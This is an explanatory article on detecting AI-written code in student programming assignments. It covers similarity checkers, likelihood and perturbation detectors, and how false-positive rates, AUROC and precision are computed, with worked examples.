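# Detecting AI-generated code in programming assignments: methods and error rates

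## The detection problem and how errors are counted

AI code detection means judging from source code alone whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Programming teachers care about detection because students do much of their graded work at home, where a model can do it for them in seconds. A detector computes a number from a submission and flags the submission if the number falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. It can fail by flagging an honest student's program or by missing one that a model wrote. Evaluating a detector means measuring how often it makes each error, and on what kind of code.

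### Two correct answers to one exercise

Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, give an exercise from an introductory Python course for non-technical students at a large US university. The student must write a function that takes a list of numbers and a positive number, and returns a copy of the list with every value reduced by that number. Given [1, 2, 5] and 2, it should return [-1, 0, 3]. Here are two answers, adapted from the kinds that Chen and colleagues contrast. The first is typical of a student:

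```python
def decrease_elements_by_x(values, x):
    result = []
    for v in values:
        result.append(v - x)
    return result
```

The second is typical of a model:

```python
def decrease_elements_by_x(numbers, x):
    # Subtract x from each number in the list
    return [number - x for number in numbers]
```

Both are correct. The second has an unrequested comment and a list comprehension, a one-line form of the loop that the course never taught. Chen and colleagues treat both features as signs of plagiarism. But a student who learned Python at school might well write the second version, and a model told to stick to simple loops will produce the first. Marking the output doesn't help either. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT 3.5 solved every coding question in a first-semester Java course on the first try. Any evidence has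 to come from how the code is written, and these samples are three to five lines long.

### Why similarity checkers have nothing to match

Before language models, a dishonest submission usually had a source, often another student's file. MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a free service that dates from 1994, looks for that source by comparing all the submissions in a batch with one another. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the method. MOSS first removes differences such as spacing and variable names, so renaming `total` to `sum` doesn't hide copying. It splits the remaining text into overlapping strings of k characters and converts each string into a number, called a hash. It then slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window as a fingerprint. Two files that share a stretch of at least w + k − 1 characters always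 share a fingerprint. MOSS ignores matches shorter than k characters because they are mostly common idioms. Finally, it discards matches with code that the instructor handed out and ranks pairs of files by how many fingerprints they share.

The result is a list of similar pairs, with no explanation of why they are similar. MOSS's own page, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, calls it a misuse to rely on the scores alone and leaves the judgment to a person who reads the code. Schleimer and colleagues count only hash collisions, where the matching text isn't there at all, as false positives when they write that users have never reported one. Their claim doesn't cover code that is similar for innocent reasons. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) cites an analysis of short exercises, such as subtracting x from a list, that have few possible solutions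 of about ten lines each. MOSS flagged 93% of those submissions as similar, without any evidence of cheating.

Comparing submissions with one another also works poorly on AI-generated code, because a model writes a new program at each request and the batch contains no original to find. Programs from the same model resemble one another somewhat. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, had GPT-4 write 50 programs for each of three Java tasks and compared them using JPlag, an open-source tool similar to MOSS. The median similarity between two GPT-4 programs was 20% to 33%, depending on the task, against 0% to 6% for unrelated student programs. Even so, a teacher looking for copied work would not open a pair that matched at 25%. Wang and colleagues, for instance, set their cutoffs at 90% for JPlag and 70% for MOSS. In batches of 100 submissions,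 both tools did poorly when 5 came from ChatGPT and much better when 50 did, since enough requests yield near-duplicates. Even these results overstate how well the tools would work in a classroom, because a submission counted as caught only if its closest match was a known AI solution, and a teacher doesn't start out knowing which solutions those are.

In *The Clash of Codes*, Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino (2026) compared two cohorts of an introductory Python course at a Dutch university. The 2022 cohort took the course in September, two months before ChatGPT was released. The 2024 cohort had the same instructor and the same three take-home assignments. For each of 1,614 submissions, they recorded the highest JPlag similarity to any other submission from the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 2024 cohort, they also measured similarity to two fixed AI solutions, one from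 ChatGPT and one from Gemini, and kept the higher value.

| Assignment | Median similarity to closest classmate, 2022 → 2024 | Share with an exact match (1.0), 2022 → 2024 | Median similarity to AI solution, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: arithmetic | 0.947 → 1.000 | 48.2% → 52.0% | 0.643 |
| 2: functions, files, dictionaries | 1.000 → 0.439 | 61.4% → 1.3% | 0.190 |
| 3: classes and inheritance | 0.416 → 0.692 | 0.0% → 1.5% | 0.507 |

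On Assignment 2, exact matches between classmates nearly disappeared. On Assignment 3, programs became more similar but not identical, as one would expect if many students were consulting the same few models. Results for Assignment 1 barely changed, probably because simple arithmetic leaves little room for variety in any year.

Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues interpret the pattern as a move from copying classmates toward AI-like solutions, but they make no causal claim because they had no record of which tools each student used. Their caution is warranted, because the submissions for Assignment 2, where copying collapsed, also look the least like the AI solutions. Students may have prompted the models in different ways and got different programs, or they may have done the work themselves. The study also didn't compare the AI solutions with the 2022 submissions, which predate ChatGPT and would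 have shown how much resemblance arises without AI. The collapse in exact matches is the firmer finding, and it matters most to a teacher who relies on JPlag, because the tool went from matching most of the class on Assignment 2 to matching almost nobody.

Chen and colleagues found a related shift using a different method. They followed 983 students over the two semesters on either side of ChatGPT's spread and concluded that the main source of plagiarized homework had moved from answer-sharing sites such as Chegg to ChatGPT.

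### From code to a score, and from a score to a verdict

With no source to match, a detector must find evidence in the submission itself. Many detectors do this with a language model of their own. The model splits code into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket, a name or part of a name. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the student's answer above, it will give `append` nearly all the probability after `result.` inside the loop. The name `result` was less predictable, since `new_list` or `output` would have worked as well.

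Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole program. Because that number is tiny and shrinks with length, detectors usually take logarithms and average them over the T tokens:

score = (1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.8 (invented figures). Their average log-probability is −0.40. If the student had replaced the second token with an odd name that had a probability of 0.01, the average would drop to −1.25. The method assumes that AI-generated code is predictable to a language model, so a score near zero suggests AI. The generator that wrote the code and the detector's scoring model, which measures how predictable the code is, may be different models, and the teacher normally does not know which generator a student used.

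Other detectors compute their number differently, for example by counting comments or by training a network to output one, but they always end by comparing it with a threshold. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) label a program human if its average score is above the threshold and AI otherwise. Their score measures the scoring model's uncertainty, so low values point to AI. The code itself does not determine the threshold. A common choice is to score a collection of programs known to be human-written and set the threshold so that only 1% of them are labeled AI, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do for their own detector in *From Tokens to Files*.

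### Counting errors on 200 submissions

A hypothetical detector gives each submission a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more AI-like. Its test set has 100 human and 100 AI submissions. The table shows what happens as the threshold is lowered. The numbers are made up, but they follow much the same pattern as real ones.

| Flag scores of | Human flagged | AI flagged | FPR | TPR | FNR | Precision | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
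|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 1 | 20 | 1% | 20% | 80% | 95% | 59.5% | 0.52 |
| 80 or more | 10 | 70 | 10% | 70% | 30% | 87.5% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 60 or more | 25 | 90 | 25% | 90% | 10% | 78% | 82.5% | 0.82 |
| 0 or more | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |

Take the row for scores of 80 or more:

- The **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of human-written submissions that the detector flags: 10 of 100, or 10%.
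- The **true-positive rate** (TPR), also called recall, is the share of AI-generated submissions that it flags: 70%.
- The **false-negative rate** (FNR) is the share of AI-generated submissions that it misses. This is one minus the TPR, so 30%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged submissions that really are AI-generated: 70 of 80, or 87.5%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: 160 of 200, or 80%.
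- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and true-positive rate for one class. For the AI class it is 0.78. For the human class, the detector passes 120 submissions as human and is right about 90 of them, so precision is 75%, the rate of human work correctly passed is 90%, and F1 is 0.82.
- **Macro F1** is the average of the two F1 values, here 0.80.

The **base rate** is the share of all submissions that are AI-generated. It is 50% here only because the test set was built that way. The FPR and TPR don't depend on it, but precision does. With 20 AI and 180 human submissions, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 14 AI programs and 18 human ones. Its precision would be 44%, so any one flagged submission would be less likely to be AI-generated than in the test set.

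The bottom row shows a detector that flags every submission. It misses no AI code and its accuracy is 50%, but it also flags every honest student's work. If 90% of the submissions had come from a model, its accuracy would be 90%. Its F1 for the AI class is 0.67, which looks passable, and its macro F1 is 0.33 only because its F1 for the human class is zero. Readers can therefore infer little about the risk to honest students from an accuracy or F1 figure quoted without a false-positive rate.

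Maximizing accuracy also leads to the wrong threshold. In the table, accuracy peaks at 82.5%, where the detector flags a quarter of the honest students. Xu and colleagues ran one version of their detector on 19,445 human-written files from repositories created before 2022. It flagged 0.60% of the files (about 117) with the threshold set for a 1% FPR, and 4.73% (about 920) with the threshold that maximized accuracy on their development data.

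**AUROC** (or AUC) measures a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI submission gets a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that human code tends to get the more AI-like score. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one AI and one human submission. The AI submission scores higher in 8,740 of them, counting a pair within the same score band as half, so the AUROC is 0.874. Even so, the detector's **TPR at 1% FPR**, the share of AI code it catches when the threshold falsely flags only 1% of human code, is 20% (top row).

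The two numbers can differ so much because the 1% threshold depends on the few human programs that look most like AI. In the example that is a single program. It figures in only 100 of the 10,000 pairs, so AUROC hardly registers it, yet it decides how high the threshold must go. (It also makes the measure shaky on small test sets. Xu and colleagues used 2,541 human files, where 1% is about 25.)

Their results show the same gap on real code. On files that models wrote from a specification, a classifier built on CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, reached an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 48.9% of the AI files at 1% FPR. A classifier built on CodeT5+ reached 0.911 and caught 35.5%. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written prose, reports TPR at 1% FPR first for this reason. Ashkenazi and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 0.94 and a TPR of roughly 84%, but that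 TPR is at a 10% FPR, which would mean flagging ten of every hundred honest students.

Sağlam and Schmid object to judging similarity checkers at any fixed cutoff, because similarity varies too much between assignments for one cutoff to suit them all, and because a researcher can pick a cutoff that favors a preferred tool. They compare whole distributions of scores instead. Their objection is a fair criticism of research practice, and fixing the FPR in advance partly answers it by removing the researcher's free choice of cutoff. But a teacher still has to decide which submissions to investigate, which means applying a threshold, even an unstated one.

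### The families of detector

Detectors differ mainly in where the score comes from. Likelihood methods use token probabilities directly to measure how predictable the code is. Perturbation methods make small changes to the code, or have a model rewrite it, and measure how much the score changes or how much of the original remains. Both are usually zero-shot, meaning they need no labelled examples of human and AI code. Style methods measure habits of layout, naming and structure, such as the comment and the list comprehension in the second answer above. Comparison within an assignment checks a submission against the rest of the class's work, what the course has taught, or AI answers to the same task. Trained classifiers learn the difference from code labelled as human or AI, and they also learn the peculiarities of that code.

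## Perplexity and other measures of how predictable the code is

Perplexity is the usual measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. It is the average log-probability of the tokens with the sign flipped and the logarithm undone:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each token. It is 1 if the model gives every token that appears a probability of 1, and k if every token is one of k equally likely options.

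If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.223, −0.051 and −0.693. These average −0.268, so the perplexity is exp(0.268), or about 1.31. If the last token were instead an unusual variable name with a probability of 0.05, the average would fall to −0.844 and the perplexity would rise to about 2.33. In a function of 40 tokens, the same name would raise perplexity by only 6%, because the average includes more tokens.

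Perplexity ranks programs in the reverse order of average log-probability, so a detector has the same AUROC with either measure. Results that papers list under "log p(x)" therefore also apply to perplexity.

### Ranks, entropy and burstiness

Log-rank measures surprise by each token's rank in the scoring model's predictions. At each step, the model sorts its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the detector records the rank of the token that actually appears. Log-rank is the average logarithm of those ranks. In the first version of the example above, every token has a probability of at least one half, so each ranks first and the average is log 1 = 0. If the odd variable name ranks sixth, the average is (0 + 0 + 0 + log 6)/4, or 0.45.

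In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) divided the average log-probability by the average log-rank and dropped the minus sign. They expected this ratio, called LRR, to be larger for machine-written text. On news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, LRR reached average AUROCs of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.96, compared with 0.81, 0.76 and 0.93 for plain log-probability. These tests scored each text with the same model that generated it, an advantage teachers don't have.

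The ratio did not work on code when Ashkenazi and colleagues tested it on two collections of Python problems: MBPP, which has entry-level exercises, and APPS, which has longer tasks and solutions by many different people. LRR averaged 0.45 on MBPP and 0.38 on APPS, both worse than guessing. On very short programs the ratio may be undefined, because the denominator is zero if every token ranks first.

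Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, regardless of which token came next. At one position it is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many are plausible. A detector averages it over the program.

Burstiness is the variation in perplexity from line to line. It is meant to distinguish people, who mix routine lines with odd ones, from models, whose lines are more similar in predictability. Suppose two hypothetical four-line programs both have an average perplexity of 1.5. If one has 1.5 on every line, its standard deviation is 0. If the other has 1.1 on three lines and 2.7 on the fourth, its standard deviation is 0.69. A five-line exercise gives only five numbers from which to estimate this variation.

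### Binoculars: dividing by the expected surprise

Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine-generated text, but perplexity also depends on the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer follows naturally from the prompt, but a scoring model given only the answer assigns it very high perplexity, and the detector classifies it as human-written.

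Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by having two closely related models read the text. The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under model A. The denominator, the log cross-perplexity, measures how surprising model B's predictions and model A's are to one another, averaged over the text's T tokens:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ over positions Σ over tokens v of p_A(v) × log p_B(v)

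Suppose that only two tokens are possible at one position. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The denominator is 0.8 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.526. If the text continues with the more likely token, the numerator is −log 0.8 = 0.223 and the ratio is 0.42. If it continues with the other, the numerator is 1.609 and the ratio is 3.06. Where any continuation would be surprising, the denominator rises as well, so a strange topic alone doesn't make a text look human. Binoculars labels a text machine-written if it scores below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

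On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output at an FPR of 0.01%. It did less well on human text that models have memorized. It classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-written, and the US Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, still uses Binoculars as a baseline, with newer pairs of models. Hans and colleagues did not test source code, so their results for prose may not hold for Python homework.

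### Is AI code really more predictable?

The assumption that AI code is more predictable is reasonable in principle, because a model writes by choosing probable tokens, while people have habits of their own. But a programming language leaves both with few choices. In a Python function definition, for example, both normally have to put a colon after the closing bracket.

Ye, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how common such forced tokens are in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*. Under the scoring model Llama-13B, over 70% of code tokens had an entropy below 1, which means less uncertainty than a choice between two or three equally likely options, depending on the base of the logarithm. Entropy varied more in ordinary text. Tokens that everyone must write carry no information about the author, but they still count in the average and dilute the signal from the few that do.

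The scores do poorly as a result. With CodeLlama as the scoring model, Ye and colleagues got average AUROCs of 0.62 on APPS and 0.55 on MBPP for log-probability, and 0.65 and 0.62 for log-rank. Ashkenazi and colleagues got 0.66 and 0.75 for log-probability on the same datasets. The choice of generators explains only some of the difference, since the results also differed on MBPP solutions written by the same model, CodeLlama-13B, where one team found 0.51 and the other 0.70. Small decisions about prompts and data cleaning may matter as much as the method. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52 for log-probability, log-rank and two other detectors, about the same as guessing, but it proposes a rival technique, so the researchers had no reason to optimize these detectors.

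Boilerplate makes the problem worse in a classroom. Import lines, input loops and the standard `if __name__ == "__main__":` are predictable in anyone's file, and so is the instructor's starter code. Suppose a submission has 60 tokens of starter code with an average log-probability of −0.1 and 40 tokens of the student's own code with an average of −1.0. The student's part has a perplexity of 2.72, but the whole file has a perplexity of 1.58. Like MOSS, a likelihood detector could discount handed-out code. It could keep that code as context for its predictions but leave those tokens out of the average.

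The model that scores the code is usually not the one that generated it. Commercial models are too large for a teacher to run, and their makers often don't release token probabilities, so detectors use small open models instead. However, a model doesn't necessarily detect its own code best. Ashkenazi and colleagues reported that CodeLlama-7B's log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.68 on its own MBPP solutions, but 0.83 on CodeGemma's and 0.81 on Claude 3 Haiku's. On this evidence, finding out which model a student used would not make the method reliable.

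### The missing assignment prompt

The most important information the scoring model lacks is the assignment. Ashkenazi and colleagues compared human and AI versions of MBPP solutions and of short stories, measuring the mean entropy of each text with and without the prompt. Without the prompt, entropy still separated human from AI stories fairly well, but the values for human and AI code overlapped. Including the prompt improved the separation for both stories and code.

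One example is a function that checks whether two integers have opposite signs, whose whole body is `return ((x ^ y) < 0)`. If the function is named `func`, the model assigns a low probability to the exclusive-or operator `^`, no matter who wrote the code. If the model is also given the task, it assigns the operator a much higher probability.

In mathematical terms, the probability of a program x without its prompt is an average over every task t that it might have been written for:

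P(x) = ∫ P(x | t) P(t) dt

Code can have a low probability under a language model because its style is unusual or only because the task is. A student and a model answering the same exercise share the task, so its effect on the probability doesn't help to tell their code apart. Conditioning on the task removes this effect, so the resulting probability mostly reflects how the code is written.

The effect was large. When Ashkenazi and colleagues gave CodeLlama-7B the original task, the AUROC of mean entropy rose from 0.52 to 0.92 on APPS and from 0.56 to 0.92 on MBPP. For cases where the task is unknown, their method, Approximated Task Conditioning, reconstructs it:

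1. CodeLlama reads the submission and writes a one-line task that would probably lead a model to produce similar code.
2. The detector places that task in front of the submission and computes the entropy at each code token. Comments stay in the input, where they act as small task descriptions, but don't count in the average.
3. It repeats this with up to four reconstructed tasks, averages the results and labels the program AI-generated if the entropy is low.

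With only one reconstructed task, the method scored 0.90 on APPS and 0.92 on MBPP, taking about a second per program. At a 10% false positive rate, the full method caught roughly 84% of AI code. At the same rate, plain log-probability under CodeLlama-7B caught 33% on MBPP and 27% on APPS, and plain entropy caught 11% on each, compared with 10% for guessing.

A teacher has the assignment text and could give it to the detector directly. The test conditions favored the method, though, because the generators were given the same task that the detector later received or reconstructed. A student may add instructions such as "use only simple loops" or ask for help with one function at a time. Ashkenazi and colleagues also used generators from 2024 and earlier, and left edited AI code to future work.

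### A test across eight languages

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *From Tokens to Files*, tested likelihood scores on a much wider range of code in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. From CodeNet, an IBM collection of real submissions, they selected 729 programming puzzles that had human solutions in all eight of C, C++, C#, Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust. They drew two human solutions per puzzle in each language, 11,664 in total, and had GPT-3.5 generate the same number. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 each generated another 500. Every comparison used 500 human and 500 AI programs.

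The team applied eight scores, each with six scoring models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They call all eight "perplexity", which makes their headline results easy to misread. The best AUROCs, 0.904 in C and 0.921 in C++, come from DetectCodeGPT, which adds spaces and blank lines to a program and measures how its score changes. Plain log-probability did less well in both languages:

| Language | Log-probability: mean of six scoring models | Log-probability: worst to best scoring model | Best of all eight scores |
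|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.90 |
| C# | 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Rust | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ruby | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Python | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Go | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.73 | 0.73 |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods work only in C and C++. They attribute this to C programmers having to write by hand what Python programmers get from a library. To find a median in C, for example, a programmer sorts the array and picks out the middle, which leaves room for personal style, while a Python programmer imports `median`. This explanation fits the poor results in Python and Ruby, but not the results in C#, which also has a large library and where log-probability reached 0.90 with the right scoring model.

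The range in the third column is the more serious problem for a user. On Rust code, log-probability scored 0.90 with the model Phi-1 and 0.39 with StarCoder. The team found no significant correlation between a scoring model's size and its results, and Phi-1, often the best, is one of the two smallest. The last column shows the best of 48 combinations, chosen after the results were known. A teacher can't make that choice without a labelled set of human and AI submissions.

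Entropy is even less dependable, because researchers disagree about whether AI code has higher or lower entropy than human code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues assume it is higher and report a mean AUROC of 0.39 in C++. Ashkenazi and colleagues assume it is lower and report 0.38 for plain entropy in C++. If both teams calculated their figures using their stated assumptions, each would have got a higher AUROC with the opposite assumption.

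Longer programs were easier to classify. The mean AUROC for log-probability rose from 0.61 on solutions of up to 20 lines to 0.67 on medium ones and 0.78 on those over 50 lines. The best AUROC from any score rose from 0.70 to 0.77 and then 0.88. Language may explain some of this increase, since the longest group had no Python programs. The difficulty of the puzzle made little difference, with means of 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64 from easy to hard.

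Methods that score altered copies of a program take longer. On one Nvidia A100 graphics card, log-probability took about 0.27 seconds per program, DetectCodeGPT about 12 seconds, and DetectGPT, an older perturbation method, about 153 seconds. For 200 submissions, the totals are under a minute, about 40 minutes and about eight and a half hours, respectively.

The study's strongest claim for likelihood scores is that they perform about equally well on code from different generators. The best score reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GPT-3.5, 0.81 on GPT-4o, 0.82 on Gemini 1.0 and 0.80 on Llama 3.1. GPTSniffer, a classifier that the team trained on GPT-3.5's code, fell from 0.92 on that model to 0.75 on Gemini, but it still had the higher AUROC on three of the four generators. The steadiest likelihood scores were again the ones that alter the code.

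Xu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that averaging loses useful information, since a program with a few very surprising tokens can have the same mean as one that is mildly surprising throughout. They propose counting how often perplexity passes a threshold, or giving a classifier the whole sequence of values, which would make more use of burstiness. They also suggest highlighting low-perplexity lines to show which parts of a file a model wrote. They tested none of these ideas, and the last would probably also highlight common lines that students write themselves, such as `for i in range(n):`.

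### Short first-year exercises

These scores do worst on concise languages and short programs, and an introductory Python course combines both. The study's figures for short code may even be too favourable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues left out every puzzle whose human solutions were all under 30 lines, because they considered such problems trivial and rare in real work. That rule would exclude an exercise such as subtracting a number from each item in a list. The short programs they did test were answers to puzzles for which at least one human solution ran to 30 lines or more.

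Short code is hard to classify partly because the scoring model has little context at the start. In one example from the study, CodeLlama assigned a probability of 0.20 to a line's opening indentation and 0.31 to `return`, then 0.98 and 0.99 to the next two tokens. Ten uncertain tokens at the start make up a quarter of a 40-token exercise but a fortieth of a 400-token program. They raise the perplexity of both human and AI code, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues warn that short AI programs can pass as human. Models also tend to write shorter answers than people do. About 75% of the GPT-3.5 solutions had fewer than 30 lines, compared with 35% of the human ones.

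The other difficulty is that a simple exercise has few sensible answers, as the exact matches on the Dutch course's arithmetic assignment suggest. If a student and a model write the same five lines, any method that looks only at the text will give both the same score. Students who follow the course's examples closely are then the most likely to be falsely flagged, because following the examples makes their code predictable.

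MBPP is the closest of these collections to first-year work. In a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, a 10% FPR would again flag 18 honest students, but plain log-probability would catch only six or seven of the AI programs. Only about one in four flagged submissions would be AI-generated. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these false flags, but at a 1% FPR, likelihood scores detect almost none of the code that 2026 models write.

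## Perturbation and rewriting tests

A perturbation test changes a program slightly, scores the altered copy, and uses the change in score to infer whether a person or an AI wrote the program. A plain likelihood score compares one program with everyone else's, so an unusual exercise can make AI code look human. A perturbation test largely avoids this problem by comparing the program with altered copies of itself, since an unusual exercise lowers all of their scores together.

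### DetectGPT: how far the probability drops

The method began with prose. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, reasoned that a model picks probable tokens, so its text should lie near a local peak of the model's own probability. Almost any small rewording then makes the text less probable. People don't write to suit a model, and rewording their text may move the probability either way. DetectGPT measures the average drop:

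d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(copy 1) + … + log p(copy k)]

Here are two invented programs with four altered copies each:

| Author | log p of original | log p of copies | Mean of copies | d | d ÷ standard deviation of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −20 | −26, −24, −27, −23 | −25 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Student | −34 | −33, −37, −32, −36 | −34.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

DetectGPT uses the last column, because dividing by the standard deviation raised AUROC by about 0.02.

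Mitchell and colleagues made the altered copies with T5, a model that fills gaps in text. T5 replaced two-word spans until it had changed 15% of the words. The replacements have to be plausible, because random words lower the probability of any text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Random filling worked poorly in their tests. Accuracy kept improving as they added copies, up to about 100.

On news articles generated by five models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for plain log-probability. On stories, the scores were closer, at 0.97 and 0.95. These tests used each generator to score its own text, and results got worse when a different model did the scoring.

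### Fast-DetectGPT: one pass instead of a hundred

DetectGPT is slow because a changed word alters the context of every later token, so the scoring model has to process each copy again. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid this by never building full copies. At each position they keep the real preceding text and consider which other tokens could have come next. A single pass of the scoring model already gives the probabilities of all of them. The score is

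d(x) = [log p(x) − μ] / σ

where μ is the log-probability to expect if every token were a random draw from the model's predictions, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity.

If only two tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected log-probability is 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.50. The likelier token's log-probability is 0.28 above this, and the other's is 1.11 below. A text that has the likelier token at 36 such positions in a row scores 3.0. Bao and colleagues report that AI-written prose typically scores around 3 and human prose around 0.

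When the same model does both the sampling and the scoring, μ is the negative of the total entropy. Fast-DetectGPT therefore subtracts the actual surprise from the expected surprise, whereas Binoculars divides the actual by the expected. Forced tokens, such as colons, add almost nothing to Fast-DetectGPT's numerator or to σ, which should help on code.

On the same set of news passages, Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds and DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours. Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate on prose from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Using other models for scoring, it had an average AUROC of 0.93, against 0.72 for DetectGPT, and detected 80% of ChatGPT's text at a 1% FPR.

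### Why refilling fails on code

DetectGPT performs poorly on code. Ye and colleagues measured an average AUROC of about 0.60 on both APPS and MBPP. *ChatGPT-Generated Code Assignment Detection Using Perplexity of Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and Sheng, 2024) reports between 0.42 and 0.56 in six languages. DetectGPT flagged nothing in that test, so its false-positive rate was 0% and its false-negative rate was 100%.

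One reason, according to *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is that refilling easily breaks a program. For example, if the gap-filling model replaces `v` with `i` in the line `result.append(v - x)` from the student's answer at the start, the line refers to a variable that doesn't exist. The scoring model then assigns the copy a low probability whether a person or an AI wrote the original, so human code shows the same drop as AI code.

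Forced tokens probably cause the opposite failure. If the masked span has only one sensible filling, the gap-filling model will reproduce the original code exactly, so the drop is zero and AI-generated code looks human-written.

### DetectGPT4Code: refilling whole lines

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Codes*, changed three things:

1. They mask whole lines, and Incoder-6B, a model that can fill gaps in code, writes new ones. Masking eight lines worked best. They make 20 copies of each program.
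2. PolyCoder-160M, a small open code model, does the scoring, because GPT-4 doesn't reveal its probabilities. It had the best average of the 11 models they tried, including some with billions of parameters.
3. Only the end of the program counts toward the score. The detector computes the probability of the last 10% or 1% of the tokens, given everything before them.

The third change excludes the opening of the program, which scoring models predict badly, from the score. But it leaves little text to score. The APPS solutions in the test averaged 470 characters, so the last 1% is about five characters. The detector therefore measures only whether changes to earlier lines make the final token or two harder to predict.

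The test was small. Yang and colleagues started with 165 competition problems from a collection called CodeContests, in Python and Java, and kept 102 after discarding those with long answers. They added 135 competition-level problems from APPS. (*ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) gives the size as 102 Python and 165 Java snippets, which seems to mix the counts before and after filtering.)

| Generator | Mean AUROC, DetectGPT | Mean AUROC, DetectGPT4Code | AI code caught at 10% FPR, DetectGPT4Code |
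|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 31% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 44% |

Yang and colleagues chose a 10% FPR because, with about 100 human programs, a 1% rate would have allowed only one false positive. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves unknown the detection rate at a low FPR, which is the figure a teacher most needs.

There are other reasons for caution. The detector scored the last 10% of the tokens for GPT-4 and the last 1% for the other two generators, but a teacher doesn't know which generator a student used and so can't tell which setting to use. In the experiment on how many lines to mask, two datasets have identical results to two decimal places at two settings, which looks like a copying mistake. When Ashkenazi and colleagues tried to reproduce the line-masking strategy, performance went down.

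### AIGCode Detector: ranking the original among its copies

Xu and Sheng (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Code Assignments Using Perplexity of Large Language Models*, designed their detector for student work. It doesn't choose the masked spans evenly:

1. The scoring model computes the perplexity of each line, and lines with high perplexity get more masks.
2. A version of CodeBERT that Xu and Sheng fine-tuned on code fills the gaps, producing several variants.
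3. Each version, including the original, gets a score that combines overall perplexity, the variation in perplexity between lines, and burstiness.
4. The detector ranks the original among its variants. The better it ranks, the more likely it is to be AI-generated.

AI code already has low and even perplexity, so CodeBERT can do little to lower it. In a student's program, the masks cover unusual code, which CodeBERT tends to replace with something more ordinary. Suppose lower scores are more AI-like, and an AI program scores 1.4 while its variants score 1.5, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.9. The original ranks first of five. A student's program that scores 2.6, with variants at 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9, ranks fourth.

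Xu and Sheng report an average AUC of 0.87 on code from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of 2022, against 0.56 for GPTZero, a commercial detector built for prose. Xu, Xu and Sheng's two-page paper, which calls the tool CGCode Detector, gives more detail. The test used 5,214 AI programs and as many human ones, matched by language and type of problem, from IBM's CodeNet:

| Language | AUC | FPR | FNR |
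|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95 | 16% | 8% |
| Python | 0.92 | 14% | 3% |
| C++ | 0.88 | 13% | 2% |
| C# | 0.86 | 12% | 7% |
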